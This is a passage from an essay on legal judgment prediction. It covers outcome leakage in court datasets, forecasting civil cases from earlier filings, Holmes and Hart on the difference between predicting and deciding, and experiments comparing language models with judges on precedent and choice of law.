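Even when tested on cases later than its training cases, the Groningen program was not forecasting, because its input included facts taken from the finished judgments. Medvedeva and colleagues concede this about their own group's work and propose separate names for the two tasks. Forecasting uses text that existed before the ruling, while outcome classification sorts decided cases by their results, using text written with or after the decision.

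The European Court of Human Rights is one of the few courts where researchers can compare forecasting a ruling with classifying a decided case, because its summaries of communicated cases often appear years before the ruling. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that uses these summaries. Every month, the system trains a new model on all the older cases and applies it to the summaries of the cases decided that month. Its accuracy over two years was 75 percent. Whether 75 percent is a good result depends on how often the Court found a violation in those months.

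In the more direct comparison, Medvedeva and colleagues collected two descriptions of the facts for each case in one set, one from the final decision and one from the earlier summary. They trained and tested the same kinds of model on each version. They labelled a case a "violation" if the Court found a breach of any article. Cases that the Court had examined and dismissed as clearly unfounded counted as non-violations.

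The best model was a version of BERT, a neural network for processing text, adapted to long documents. Medvedeva and McBride report that its F1 score was 0.92 on facts from the final judgments and 0.64 on facts published beforehand. The cases and their outcomes were the same, so the difference in scores must come from how the facts were described.

Leakage need not account for all of that difference. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the facts in a judgment include the state's reply and whatever else emerged in between. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) notes that the score may therefore have fallen because relevant information was missing, as well as because the hints had gone. Document format may also have contributed to the difference. The Court dismisses an unfounded complaint in a different kind of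 document from a full judgment, and a model might recognise the kind of document from the way it states the facts. Whatever the explanation, a lawyer who needs a forecast lacks the same information, so 0.64 is the relevant score.

Medvedeva and colleagues summarise another experiment, in which a model's score rose when it received officials' own assessments. The model predicted whether the bar association would investigate complaints of misconduct against American lawyers. With the text of the complaint, it reached an F1 score of at most 0.52. Adding details such as the lawyer's history raised the score only to 0.55, but also adding the codes that the association's staff had assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70. To assign those codes, staff had to read the complaint and decide what sort of misconduct it described, which is a good part of deciding whether to investigate.

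Most of the field shares the Strasbourg problem. Of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, 12 used data suitable for forecasting, and only seven of those worked from text. The 12 papers reported scores from 56 to 79 percent. Papers that relied on finished judgments reported 98 percent for Strasbourg and 99 percent for French courts. A program that reads the judgment is classifying a decided case, not forecasting a ruling, so these figures do not show that French courts are easier to forecast than the U.S. Supreme Court.

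The gap between early and late descriptions of a case may be wider in ordinary trial courts than in Strasbourg. Medvedeva and McBride explain that facts emerge during a lawsuit. Each side revises its story to answer the other's, witnesses change their accounts at the hearing, and the judge then has to decide whom to believe. For example, an employer might claim to have warned a worker twice, and the worker might deny it. If the judge believes the employer, the judgment will state the warnings as fact, and a program that reads it will be using a finding that did not exist before the ruling.

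### Two hundred phrases from the employment tribunal

Most courts do not publish early summaries, so researchers often have only the judgments. Watson and colleagues asked whether judgments can still be useful after removing the text that reveals the outcome. They studied the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. Their data cover 33,158 separate claims from 13,253 judgments, because a worker often brings several claims at once and may win only some of them.

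For each claim, the models received only a few words naming it, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words long. Language models had written both from the full judgments and were told to leave the outcome out of the fact summaries. The possible answers were "win", "loss" and "other", which covers results such as an order for more evidence. A language model also labeled the training claims. For the 1,128 test claims, a human expert read the full judgment and recorded the outcome.

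The best model was again a simple one that counted three-word phrases. The researchers had a language model mark which of the simple model's 5,000 phrases plausibly revealed the result. It marked 200, including "respondents failed to" and "claimant failed to". The researchers then trained a model on only those 200 phrases and ran two further tests with the phrases masked. For comparison, two doctoral students specialising in employment law predicted the outcomes from the same summaries.

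| Information given | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- |
| All phrases | 0.623 |
| All phrases in training, the 200 masked in the test | 0.609 |
| The 200 masked before training | 0.616 |
| Only the 200 phrases | 0.561 |
| The two law students, same summaries | about 0.51 |

The model with only 200 phrases did better than the students. It had no description of what had happened at work beyond fragments like "claimant failed to". This is strong evidence for the critics' claim that a model can score respectably without understanding the dispute.

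The comparison with the students shows little more than that. They had about 80 words to go on, and their instructions estimated about a minute and a half per claim. The models had learned from 32,030 labelled claims how often each kind succeeds. A lawyer with the case file and an afternoon to read it would be a harder test for the models.

The result in the third row is the best evidence against the critics so far. When the researchers masked the 200 phrases before training, the score fell by less than one point. The unmasked model had used these giveaways, and had put large weights on some of them, but other information worked almost as well. If the giveaways had been the main source of the model's success, masking them should have lowered the score much more. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments are usable as data if researchers treat them as contaminated and check them. That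 position is reasonable on this evidence, and it is more useful than telling researchers to wait for court files that may never become public.

The strength of the reply depends on whether the 200 phrases are the right ones, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Two lawyers checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73 percent. The language model agreed with one lawyer on 67 percent and with the other on 53 percent. Some of its choices look wrong. It marked "unauthorised deduction from", which the phrase-counting model treated as a sign of a win. But an unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim, and workers know they are bringing one before any judge has ruled. It also marked "sought to amend", which describes a step a party takes while the case is still open. With such phrases on the list, some of the 0.561 reflects legitimate information. If the language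 model also missed phrases that do reveal the outcome, some of the 0.616 still comes from leakage.

Most of the obvious giveaways were probably gone from the fact summaries before the experiment began, because the language model that wrote them had instructions to leave out the outcome. At least one of the two students still found the outcome revealed in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, and nearly all the models did better on those claims than on the rest. But the starting score of 0.62 was far below the 0.92 of the Strasbourg model that read the facts in full, so it may have had little room to fall. The test set is also too small to measure a loss of one point reliably.

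Masking cannot fix the problem that worried Pasquale and Cashwell most, which is how a court chooses the facts it reports. If a tribunal leaves out a worker's long record of good service because it does not affect the result, there is no phrase to delete. Measuring the effect of such omissions requires going back to what the parties wrote before the ruling, as the Strasbourg comparison did. For the tribunal, that would mean the claim and response forms, which researchers can rarely get.

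### Forecasts from earlier filings

Many court files in the United States are available for a fee. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) obtained 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 civil cases in state and federal courts across 12 states. They removed the document that recorded how each case ended and everything else filed on or after that date. They trained their model on the earliest 80 percent of cases and tested it on the rest.

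At every filing, the model makes a new estimate of how likely the plaintiff is to win, lose or settle. Its most informative inputs were the plaintiffs' win rates in earlier cases with similar documents, counting only cases that had ended before the current one began. Lawyers also reason from similar cases, but a lawyer would want to know why the earlier plaintiffs had won. The records of the judge and the law firms added little to the other inputs.

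The model was right 61 percent of the time across about 143,000 forecasts from more than 20,000 cases. Always answering "settlement" would have been right 45 percent of the time. Most of the model's advantage does not require a close reading of the documents, since a version with only basic information, such as the type of case, the kinds of parties and the status of any motions, reached 58 percent. When the researchers trained the full model in some states and tested it in others, its accuracy fell to 54 percent.

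The model was much more accurate in some cases than in others. When it gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90 percent, it was right 97 percent of the time, and for losses the figure was 95 percent. It made forecasts that confident at only about one filing in twenty. When it put the chance of a plaintiff win in the middle of the range, it was right about half the time.

Some of the near-certain cases may have been nearly over. The inputs include whether a judge has granted part of a motion for summary judgment, which asks the court to decide without a trial, and whether a settlement is pending. Anyone following the case would have the same information, so using it is not leakage, but a forecast made after such a ruling is easier than one made when the plaintiff sues.

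The labels are also flawed, because many parties settle privately and the court file then shows only that the plaintiff dropped the case. Lera and colleagues had to count these cases as losses. Only 34 percent of their cases count as settlements, while an earlier study of two federal districts put the share at about two-thirds. So even when the model confidently forecasts a loss and the label matches, the plaintiff may have received a settlement.

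More information did not help with the hardest cases. Lera and colleagues ranked the forecasts by how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the three outcomes. When the full model and the basic one disagreed, the full model was right 90 percent of the time among the clearest cases, but the basic model did slightly better among the most uncertain. On average, forecasts did not become more certain as the case file grew. The researchers cannot tell from their data whether the law does not determine the outcome of these cases or whether the evidence that would settle them was missing from the file.

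## Why predicting a ruling differs from deciding a case

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes wrote that by "the law" he meant prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious. On that account, if a model correctly forecast every ruling from only the papers filed beforehand, there would be nothing left to learn about the law.

### Holmes and the bad man

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, said that lawyers sell predictions. Judges command the force of the state, and people pay lawyers to tell them when they risk facing it. Lawyers base these predictions on statutes, treatises and six centuries of reported cases. On this view, a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make people suffer in some way if they do or fail to do certain things.

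Holmes advised students to look at the law as a bad man would, one who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Such a man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount on the same act, unless one carries some further consequence. Holmes could think of only two such consequences, both minor. One is that a contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful.

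Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He wanted students to stop confusing law with morality, because courts do enforce bad statutes, and a client needs to know about those too.

The bad man is a client, but Holmes was a judge. When he sat on a case, what the Massachusetts court would do depended partly on what he decided. In the lecture, he criticises judges for failing to weigh the social advantages of the rules they lay down, and he does not advise them to decide cases by prediction. He argues that a judgment about competing policies, often an unconscious one, lies behind the logical form of an opinion, and that judges who made it consciously would sometimes hesitate where they are now confident.

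### Rules as reasons

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked the prediction theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). One objection, in the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, concerns a man who has a duty to report for military service but has fled the country or bribed the court, so nobody is going to punish him. If "he has a duty" meant "he will probably suffer if he disobeys", it would be a contradiction to say that he has the duty and will get away with ignoring it. But people often say such things and are understood.

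Holmes could have dismissed an objection based on ordinary usage, which did not much concern him, since he was recommending a way of looking at law for business purposes. Hart's main objection, that the prediction theory leaves out the court's reason for punishing someone, is harder to dismiss. When someone breaks a rule, an observer has grounds to predict punishment, which the theory covers, but the breach also gives the court a reason to punish.

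Hart distinguished between external and internal points of view on rules. An observer who has watched enough chess has the external view and can predict that players will move the bishop diagonally. The players have the internal view. They use the same rule to choose their moves, to object when an opponent breaks it and to admit their own mistakes. The observer's predictions are reliable largely because the players treat the rule as a standard to follow rather than as a prediction.

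A forecaster can still take into account how participants regard the rules. In the *Postscript* to the second edition of *The Concept of Law*, Hart insisted that an outsider can describe the internal point of view without sharing it. An anarchist who rejects all property law could therefore forecast property cases very well by working out what the rules require and assuming that judges will follow them.

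### The scorer's last word

In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart used an example from sport to answer a possible objection to his view, that it is pointless to say a supreme court got the law wrong if nobody can overrule it.

Players of a game can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they will mostly agree. Suppose they then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The score is now whatever the scorer says it is, in the sense that nobody can challenge it, but the scorer's job is still to apply the same rule. If a drunk or careless scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the ruling is still a mistake.

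Hart contrasts an ordinary game with "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In scorer's discretion, the scorer cannot make a mistake, and a player who states the score can only be predicting what the scorer will announce. In an ordinary game, a player who states the score is applying the same rule as the scorer, but has no authority to decide the result. If the two disagree, the player's statement doesn't affect the result, but it isn't a failed prediction, because the player wasn't predicting the scorer's decision.

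Hart thought courts are like the ordinary scorer. Their rules have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, which he called open texture, where judges have to choose. Courts have more power than scorers because their choices become precedents. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart accepted that judges have discretion but denied that it amounts to scorer's discretion. Shaw reports in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* that a 1956 essay by Hart, long thought lost, described discretion as reasoned and constrained, somewhere between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. So a judge at the uncertain edge still has reasons to weigh, while an outsider may have little to offer except what Hart called "a guarded prediction".

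A verdict does two things at once, though its finality can hide this, as *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) explains. A judge who finds an innocent man guilty makes him guilty as far as the legal system is concerned, until another court overturns the verdict. The judge also asserts that the man is guilty according to the law, and has to defend that assertion with reasons. The assertion is false, but a forecaster who predicted a guilty verdict would still have been right.

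### The argument and its premises

The difference between forecasting and deciding can be put as a short argument:

- A forecast of a ruling is correct if the court does what the forecaster said it would do.
- A judge on that court has to choose what the court does, alone or with colleagues.
- A forecast of one's own choice gives one no reason to make that choice.
- So skill in forecasting, even perfect skill, is not skill in deciding.

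Justice Alito wrote in his *Chatrie* dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy. As a forecast of the Court's ruling, this would have been absurd, because Alito already knew that six colleagues had voted the other way. A dissent need not be a forecast of what a later Court will hold either. Some dissenters do hope that a later Court will agree with them, but a justice who was certain that none ever would could still dissent without contradiction.

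On a court of nine, no justice controls the result, so each has good reason to predict how the other eight will vote. A justice might vote against hearing a case for fear of how the others would decide it, or soften a draft opinion to keep a fifth vote. A justice who is bad at these predictions will be less effective, but even a justice who is good at them must still decide how to vote.

A justice would still have a choice even if a model could predict the vote perfectly. Choosing, in the sense that matters here, means that the vote results from the justice making up their mind, and this can be true even if the decision has causes. A friend may know for certain that you will refuse a bribe, but you still have to refuse it. A clear rule also leaves a choice to make, because someone has to apply the rule and, as Hart's drunken scorer shows, can fail to.

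The argument depends mostly on the claim about forecasting one's own choice. If a judge always ruled as a machine forecast she would, the machine could pick its forecasts by coin toss and still be right every time, even though nothing about the cases had influenced the forecasts or her rulings. If she always did the opposite, the same machine would always be wrong. Once she acts on the forecasts, their accuracy depends on how she responds to them, and is no guide to which way she should rule.

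A good objection to this distinction is that forecasts can help a judge decide. If she saw a year's forecasts only after the year had ended, and they matched the rulings she had reached after careful study, she might reasonably treat a new forecast as evidence of what she would conclude if she had a week to read the file. If her careful conclusions are usually correct, the forecast is also some evidence of the correct answer, much as a trusted colleague's guess would be.

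A forecast of a judge's own decision can give her evidence about the reasons for it, but the forecast is not itself a reason. Its value as evidence depends on how good her earlier decisions were, which the forecasting record does not measure. If she has been misreading a statute for ten years, an accurate model of her decisions will predict the same error. If she follows the forecast in order to treat like cases alike, her reason is the earlier cases, and she has to check that they really are like the present one. The forecast might instead rest on which law firm filed the papers.

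With that change, the argument holds, but it shows only that a forecasting record is not enough to establish skill in deciding cases. One person or machine could still have both skills, and a model could still be better than judges at deciding cases.

### Federal judges who forecast state courts

American federal judges sometimes seem to decide cases by forecasting. Harry Tompkins was walking beside a railway line in Pennsylvania when something projecting from a passing train, apparently an open door, hit him. The railroad argued that he was a trespasser under Pennsylvania's case law, so it owed him very little care. The lower federal courts instead followed their own view of the general law. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court held that a federal court hearing a dispute governed by state law must apply that state's law, including the rules its highest court has laid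 down. Justice Louis Brandeis quoted Holmes in the majority opinion.

The state's highest court has often not ruled on the point, so federal judges predict how it would rule. Lawyers call this prediction an "*Erie* guess". In *McKenna v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a federal appeals court listed what judges may consider, including the state's precedents, analogous decisions, scholarly works and any other reliable data showing how the state court would decide.

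In an *Erie* guess, a federal judge predicts how a state's highest court would rule. The judge has a reason to act on that prediction, because *Erie* requires federal courts to apply the state's law and the state's highest court has final authority over what that law is. The justices of the state court cannot use the same method, because they would be predicting a decision they still have to make. Many states let a federal court send the question directly to the state's highest court, and the justices then have to decide it as they would any other.

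*Erie* guesses are also probably not quite forecasts in a statistician's sense. If only accuracy mattered, and the party affiliations of the state's justices predicted their votes better than precedent did, federal judges ought to rely on party. Their opinions normally discuss precedents and reasons instead. It would be strange to tell an injured worker that she lost because four of the state's seven justices usually side with insurers, even if that were the best available evidence. In practice, "predicting" the state court seems closer to working out what it should hold, given its earlier decisions.

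### A correct forecast and a wrong decision

In other cases, judges must not act on their forecasts. A group of investors sued their broker under the Securities Act of 1933. They had agreed to arbitrate disputes, but the Supreme Court had held in *Wilko v. Swan* (1953) that such agreements did not bind investors who sued under that act. Later rulings had undermined *Wilko* without overruling it. The Fifth Circuit concluded that *Wilko* was obsolete and sent the investors to arbitration.

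In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), the Supreme Court agreed with the Fifth Circuit about *Wilko*, overruled it, and affirmed the Fifth Circuit's judgment. But it also said that the Fifth Circuit should have followed *Wilko*. Lower courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent that directly controls a case, even if it rests on reasons the Court has since rejected, and leave the Supreme Court to overrule its own decisions.

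The opposite happened in *State Oil v. Khan* (1997). The Seventh Circuit thought a 1968 precedent on price-fixing was unsound and expected the Supreme Court to overrule it one day, but followed it anyway. The Supreme Court overruled the precedent and threw out the Seventh Circuit's judgment, but said the lower court had been right to follow the precedent.

The Supreme Court thought the Seventh Circuit had decided correctly and the Fifth Circuit wrongly, although a table of outcomes would list the Fifth Circuit's ruling as a success and the Seventh Circuit's as a failure. Both courts had forecast well. They differed on whether they had the authority to act on the forecast, which they could not have settled by forecasting better.

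Under this rule, a party that loses because of a precedent the Supreme Court is likely to overrule has to pay for an appeal, and the Court takes very few cases. Someone could reasonably prefer a rule that let lower courts act on near-certain forecasts, but would need reasons beyond the forecasts' accuracy, because the dispute is about what judges ought to do with them.

### What ordinary people find reasonable

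Predicting what people think comes closest to applying the law when the law itself refers to what people think. A Pepsi television advertisement showed prizes that customers could claim with points, ending with a fighter jet for 7,000,000 points. John Leonard, a business student, collected the points and asked for the jet. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), Judge Kimba Wood ruled against him, without survey evidence, because no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as an offer. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) asks whether language models could help judges check such assumptions.

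Arbel repeated three published experiments with language models in place of the human participants. In the largest, on negligence, participants read accident stories that varied in whether a neglected precaution was common and whether it was cheap. Twelve models each played 117 invented people whose backgrounds matched the American population. When the precaution was common, human participants rated negligence an average of 5 points higher on a 21-point scale, while the closest model rated it 2.6 points higher. Neither people nor models gave much weight to cost, although economics textbooks treat it as central.

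The other two experiments gave more mixed results. One described a customer who discovers a $2.99 charge hidden in the fine print. Most models gave answers close to those of lay people on whether a court would enforce the charge. But only about four of the twelve matched lay people on whether the customer had consented to it, and five were closer to a comparison group of lawyers and law students from Harvard and Yale. The other experiment tested a surprising pattern in how people think about consent under deception, and only two of the nine models reproduced it in full. Arbel calls this perhaps the most compelling evidence of the three, which overstates a result that most of the models did not fully reproduce.

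Arbel notes that testing current models on the Pepsi case would be pointless, because discussions of it were in all their training data. Law reviews published the three experiments in 2020 and 2021, so the models may also have been reproducing some of those results from their training data.

Better models could fix all of this. One that predicted public opinion perfectly would settle much of the case if "reasonable" simply meant "what most people find reasonable", but judges have not agreed that it does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that courts must in the end say what is required, because some precautions are so essential that leaving them out is inexcusable even if everyone does it. Whose opinion counts is also a legal question. Pepsi's advertisement was aimed at teenagers, and in debt-collection cases some courts ask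 about the "least sophisticated consumer" while others ask about the reasonable one.

Even on the simplest reading, the model would predict the public's views, not the judge's. Public opinion would bear on the case because a legal standard made it relevant, just as *Erie* makes the views of a state court relevant. Arbel compares models to a handy dictionary and does not want them to be judges. If a judge consults a model, Arbel would let both sides learn and challenge which model the judge used and how the judge prompted it.

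### If the stated reasons are a cover

Legal realists would object that all this assumes judges decide for the reasons they give. The realists were mostly American lawyers of the early twentieth century who built on Holmes, and many of them thought judges decide on other grounds and add the legal reasons afterwards. Holmes had already remarked that "you can give any conclusion a logical form". The success of the 2002 trees, which used almost no law, gives this view some support.

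Pasquale and Cashwell describe a modern version of the argument. Christine Remington, an assistant attorney general in Wisconsin, defended opaque sentencing algorithms by saying that a judge's head is "a black box, too". Pasquale and Cashwell reply that a judge has to explain an important decision, and that people can question and rebuke a judge who discriminates. These checks are an advantage over a secret program, but they do not answer a realist who thinks the judge's explanation is false.

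Hart replied that the realists expected too much of rules. The rule about keeping promises still exists when someone breaks a promise to visit a friend in order to stay with a person who has fallen dangerously ill, because the rule has exceptions that nobody can list in full. A judge can also apply a rule without thinking of it first, just as an experienced chess player moves without reciting the rules. The player is still applying a rule, unlike a baby who happens to push a piece to the right square, because of such things as the player's readiness to cite the rule if challenged and to criticise others who break it.

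These tests are sensible, but a judge who only pretended to follow the law could pass some of them. Hart admitted that the legal reasoning in some decisions may be for show, but thought it "surely evident" that in most it is not. He offered no data, though answering the question requires some. Experiments have since tested whether judges follow the law when it conflicts with their sympathies.

The main argument holds even if the realists are completely right. A judge who always sides with tenants and then looks for a legal reason still doesn't decide by forecasting her own vote. She votes out of sympathy for tenants, while a forecaster uses knowledge of that sympathy to predict her vote. If the realists were right, however, Hart's claim that courts can be legally wrong would fail. If judges really were playing "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer decides,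 there would be no correct legal answer for a perfect forecaster to miss. Critics could still call a ruling unjust or a hearing unfair.

Few people need to go that far. Much of the realist evidence comes from the Supreme Court, which mostly picks cases where the law is unsettled. Hart, like the realists, would expect the justices' values to matter in those cases. This evidence is much less informative about routine cases, such as a claim for unpaid rent.

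### Knowing where one stands

A long tradition treats predictability as a virtue of law itself, not just something outsiders care about. Stiglitz notes that Hart and two other leading legal philosophers, Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz, thought that law should guide people's conduct, which it can do only if they can tell in advance what it requires. Fuller wrote that citizens cannot orient themselves by law if they meet only sporadic and patternless uses of state power. Predictable law also makes it easier to comply and to settle disputes without a trial. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., began announcing earlier which judges would hear a case, partly in the hope that more parties would settle.

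On this view, judges who are easy to forecast are doing at least one part of their job well. Stiglitz suggests using forecasting models to find areas of law that give people poor guidance. In the 2024 term, criminal procedure was hard to predict, while cases about due process and judicial power were easier. Stiglitz reads this as a sign that discretion may govern criminal procedure more than rules do, though he acknowledges other explanations. For example, defendants facing prison have reason to pursue even doubtful claims, which would bring more uncertain cases to court.

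Predictability gives judges a reason to follow settled rules and explain their decisions clearly, but its value depends on where it comes from. If a judge ruled for the employer in every dismissal case, workers could predict the ruling. They could not improve their chances by learning the law, because nothing they did at work would affect the outcome.

A forecast can also come too late to guide anyone. The police in Midlothian needed to know in 2019 whether a geofence warrant was lawful, but a forecast based on the justices' questions would have had to wait until April 2026. Stiglitz's model needed that kind of information to beat a rule of always answering "reverse", so its high score on cases is poor evidence that the law was guiding people when they acted. Most of the guidance Hart had in mind happens in situations that never reach a court, because the rule is clear and people follow it.

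Stiglitz also worries about people relying too heavily on forecasts. Parties who trust a forecast tend to settle, and then no judge writes an opinion. Over time there would be fewer public explanations of what the law requires, and forecasters would have fewer recent decisions to train on.

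## Agreeing with judges, applying the law and giving sound reasons

Besides forecasting a ruling, a language model can process the briefs, decide the case and write an opinion. Anyone assessing the result has to choose a standard, such as whether the decision matches what judges decided, whether it is correct in law, or whether the opinion gives good reasons for it. Experiments show that a system can do very well by one of these standards and badly by another.

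### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, asked 32 American federal judges to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The case was real, with small changes, the briefs focused on one simple point of law, and each judge had 55 minutes. Some versions portrayed the defendant sympathetically and others unsympathetically, although his character was irrelevant to the legal point. The researchers also varied whether a precedent, which they describe as weak, supported the ruling under appeal.

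Each judge saw only one of the four versions, so the study could measure effects only by comparing groups of judges. According to the summary in MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017), the defendant's character had a large effect and the precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. With only about 16 judges on each side of a comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the precedent.

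In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges. The model's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as the model did.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They told it to consider sympathy, and it acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. When they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, it still followed the precedent. A judge has a good reason to set sympathy aside, but doing so made GPT-4o a poor forecaster of these judges, who respond to it. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the model Claude drafted and they edited, conclude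 that the tendency to follow precedent despite sympathetic facts is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. A few unsuccessful prompts can't show that, and nobody in this experiment tried training the model on judges' votes, as Stiglitz did.

*Judge AI* describes the model as following the law more accurately than the judges did. The war-crimes appeal is imperfect evidence for this, because a judge can give a weak precedent little weight without making a legal mistake, and a model that follows it every time may be giving it too much. The judges erred more clearly in letting the defendant's character affect a legal point to which it was irrelevant.

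### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Another experiment had a clearer right answer. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim for damages after a car accident. The accident happened in one state, and everyone involved lived in another. Only one of the two states capped damages, so the judges had to work out which state's law applied.

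That depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened, an old rule called *lex loci delicti*. South Dakota uses a more modern standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Under that standard, when everyone involved lives in the same state, that state's law normally governs a question like a damages cap.

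| Court sits in | Accident in | Parties live in | Correct law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

Klerman and Spamann, both law professors, determined the correct answers from their reading of the two states' doctrines. Posner and Saran used the same answers to score GPT-5 on the case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 chose the correct law every time, while the judges had done so 52 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

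This is a clear example of how agreement with judges can differ from legal correctness. A model that was always right would match these judges' rulings in only 52 percent of cases, about as often as a coin toss would. Reproducing every ruling would raise the agreement score to 100 percent, but the model would then apply the wrong state's law nearly half the time.

The judges probably did not score near 50 percent by guessing. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, report that judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to decide as though the old rule applied. A judge who always used the old rule would be right in both Wyoming versions and wrong in both South Dakota ones. In an earlier version of the study, Klerman and Spamann also note that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require the cap. A judge who never applied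 the cap would also be right in half of the versions.

Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but Posner and Saran acknowledge that a standard like South Dakota's leaves judges some discretion. Federal judges also usually have law clerks to research such technical points, but in the experiment they had to do it themselves in under an hour. Klerman and Spamann had published their study before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model's training text may have included a discussion of the answer.

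### Whether a judge should depart from the rule

Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o's strictness makes it a better judge. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). The argument is that experienced judges are better at the job than students, and the model decides like a student, so it probably lacks something judges learn from experience, such as how to tell when following precedent would produce an unjust result.

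Students have never run a trial or seen how their rulings work out in practice. Those are reasons enough not to make them judges, but they do not show that students are worse at keeping a defendant's character out of a question of law. The argument also assumes that whatever experienced judges do is good judging, which makes the agreement score the standard after all.

A better argument for departing from rules, which does not rely on what judges usually do, is that legislators write rules in advance and cannot foresee every case. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge told a prisoner that he had 17 days to file an appeal, when the statute allowed only 14. He filed on the sixteenth day. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that he was too late. The dissenters thought it intolerable to punish a man for relying on a judge's order, and many people would agree with them that a good judge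 would have heard the appeal.

The majority replied that Congress had set the time limit and courts had no authority to make exceptions to it. This is the main argument for applying rules as written. If a deadline or a damages cap is unfair, elected legislators can change it for everyone, whereas a judge who ignores it helps only the people who come before that judge. Coan and Surden (2025) point out that legal formalists have wanted to limit judges' subjectivity since at least the time of Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer. A formalist would want a judge's record to look like GPT-5's in the car-accident case.

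Whether the experiments support one side or the other depends on why the judges departed from the law. In the car-accident case, they were not showing mercy to a particular person, because Klerman and Spamann varied which party was more sympathetic and found no evidence that this mattered. The judges may have thought the cap unjust in general, but that is an objection to the statute, and nothing about this accident made it a special case.

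Other experiments have found that sympathy affects rulings where it is hard to defend. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) tested whether judges follow the law or their feelings. One of their cases, described on The Volokh Conspiracy, asked judges to decide whether a jail's policy of strip-searching all new inmates was unconstitutional. Judges were more likely to strike down the policy when the plaintiff was a college student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime. They knew that the ruling would apply to every inmate, so they cannot have been making an exception for a deserving individual. In another case, judges were more willing to admit evidence from a search when the police had found heroin than when they had found two marijuana cigarettes, although the type and amount of drug had no bearing on whether the search was lawful.

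These results favour the formalists, at least on the kind of discretion the experiments measured. They do not show that a judge should have turned Bowles away. Judges who favour likeable people and judges who make exceptions for good reasons both depart from the rule, so counting departures cannot tell them apart. *Silicon Formalism* leaves open whether error-free formalism makes the models better or worse than human judges. Posner and Saran had already written in 2025 that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions in jurisprudence.

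In those cases, both sides can at least agree on what the rule was, but Supreme Court justices often disagree about that too. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, collected cases with exactly one majority opinion and one dissent, and gave ten models the facts and the legal question for 110 of them. The models sided with the majority about 91 percent of the time. The cases date from 2005 to 2025, so the models had probably learned many of the outcomes in training, and their agreement may not mean that the majority usually had the better legal argument.

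The researchers then also gave the models an unnamed justice's profile on fourteen dimensions, such as natural law against legal positivism, and asked how that justice would answer. Accuracy rose from 9 to 41 percent for justices who had written the dissent and fell from 91 to 83 percent for those who had written the majority opinion. So the models often changed their answers to the same facts and question when given the justice's philosophy. In cases like these, someone who scores a model on "applying the law" first has to choose a theory of what the law is. Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham, raises a similar problem in a podcast discussion, Frazier and Cox (2026). She says that people who claim litigants have a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, assume that we know what "better" means.

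### Right answers from irrelevant signals

A model can also agree with a court for reasons that no lawyer would accept. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for such reasons in neural networks trained on about 11,000 of the Court's fact statements. They found that the word "represented" was one of the strongest signals.

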